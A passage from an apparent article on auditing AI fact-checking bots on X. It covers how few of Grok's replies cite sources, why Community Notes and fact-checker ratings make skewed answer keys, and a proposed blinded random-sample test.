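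Only 30.4% of Grok's replies named a source or included a link, and 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. DeepTRACE's method of comparing statements with their cited sources would be impossible for most of these replies.

Finding a fair answer key is difficult as well. X's Community Notes programme lets users write and rate notes on posts, but the site displays only notes that call a post misleading. If an auditor used these notes as the key, a bot that rated every post false would get a perfect score. Using professional fact-checkers' ratings only partly solves the problem, because fact-checkers mostly choose false claims. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of the rated claims in a collection from 39 organisations were true. An auditor using either key could easily miss a bot that wrongly rejected accurate posts from one party. A better test would draw posts at random from those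 that users questioned, and have fact-checkers rate them without seeing who wrote them or what the bot decided.
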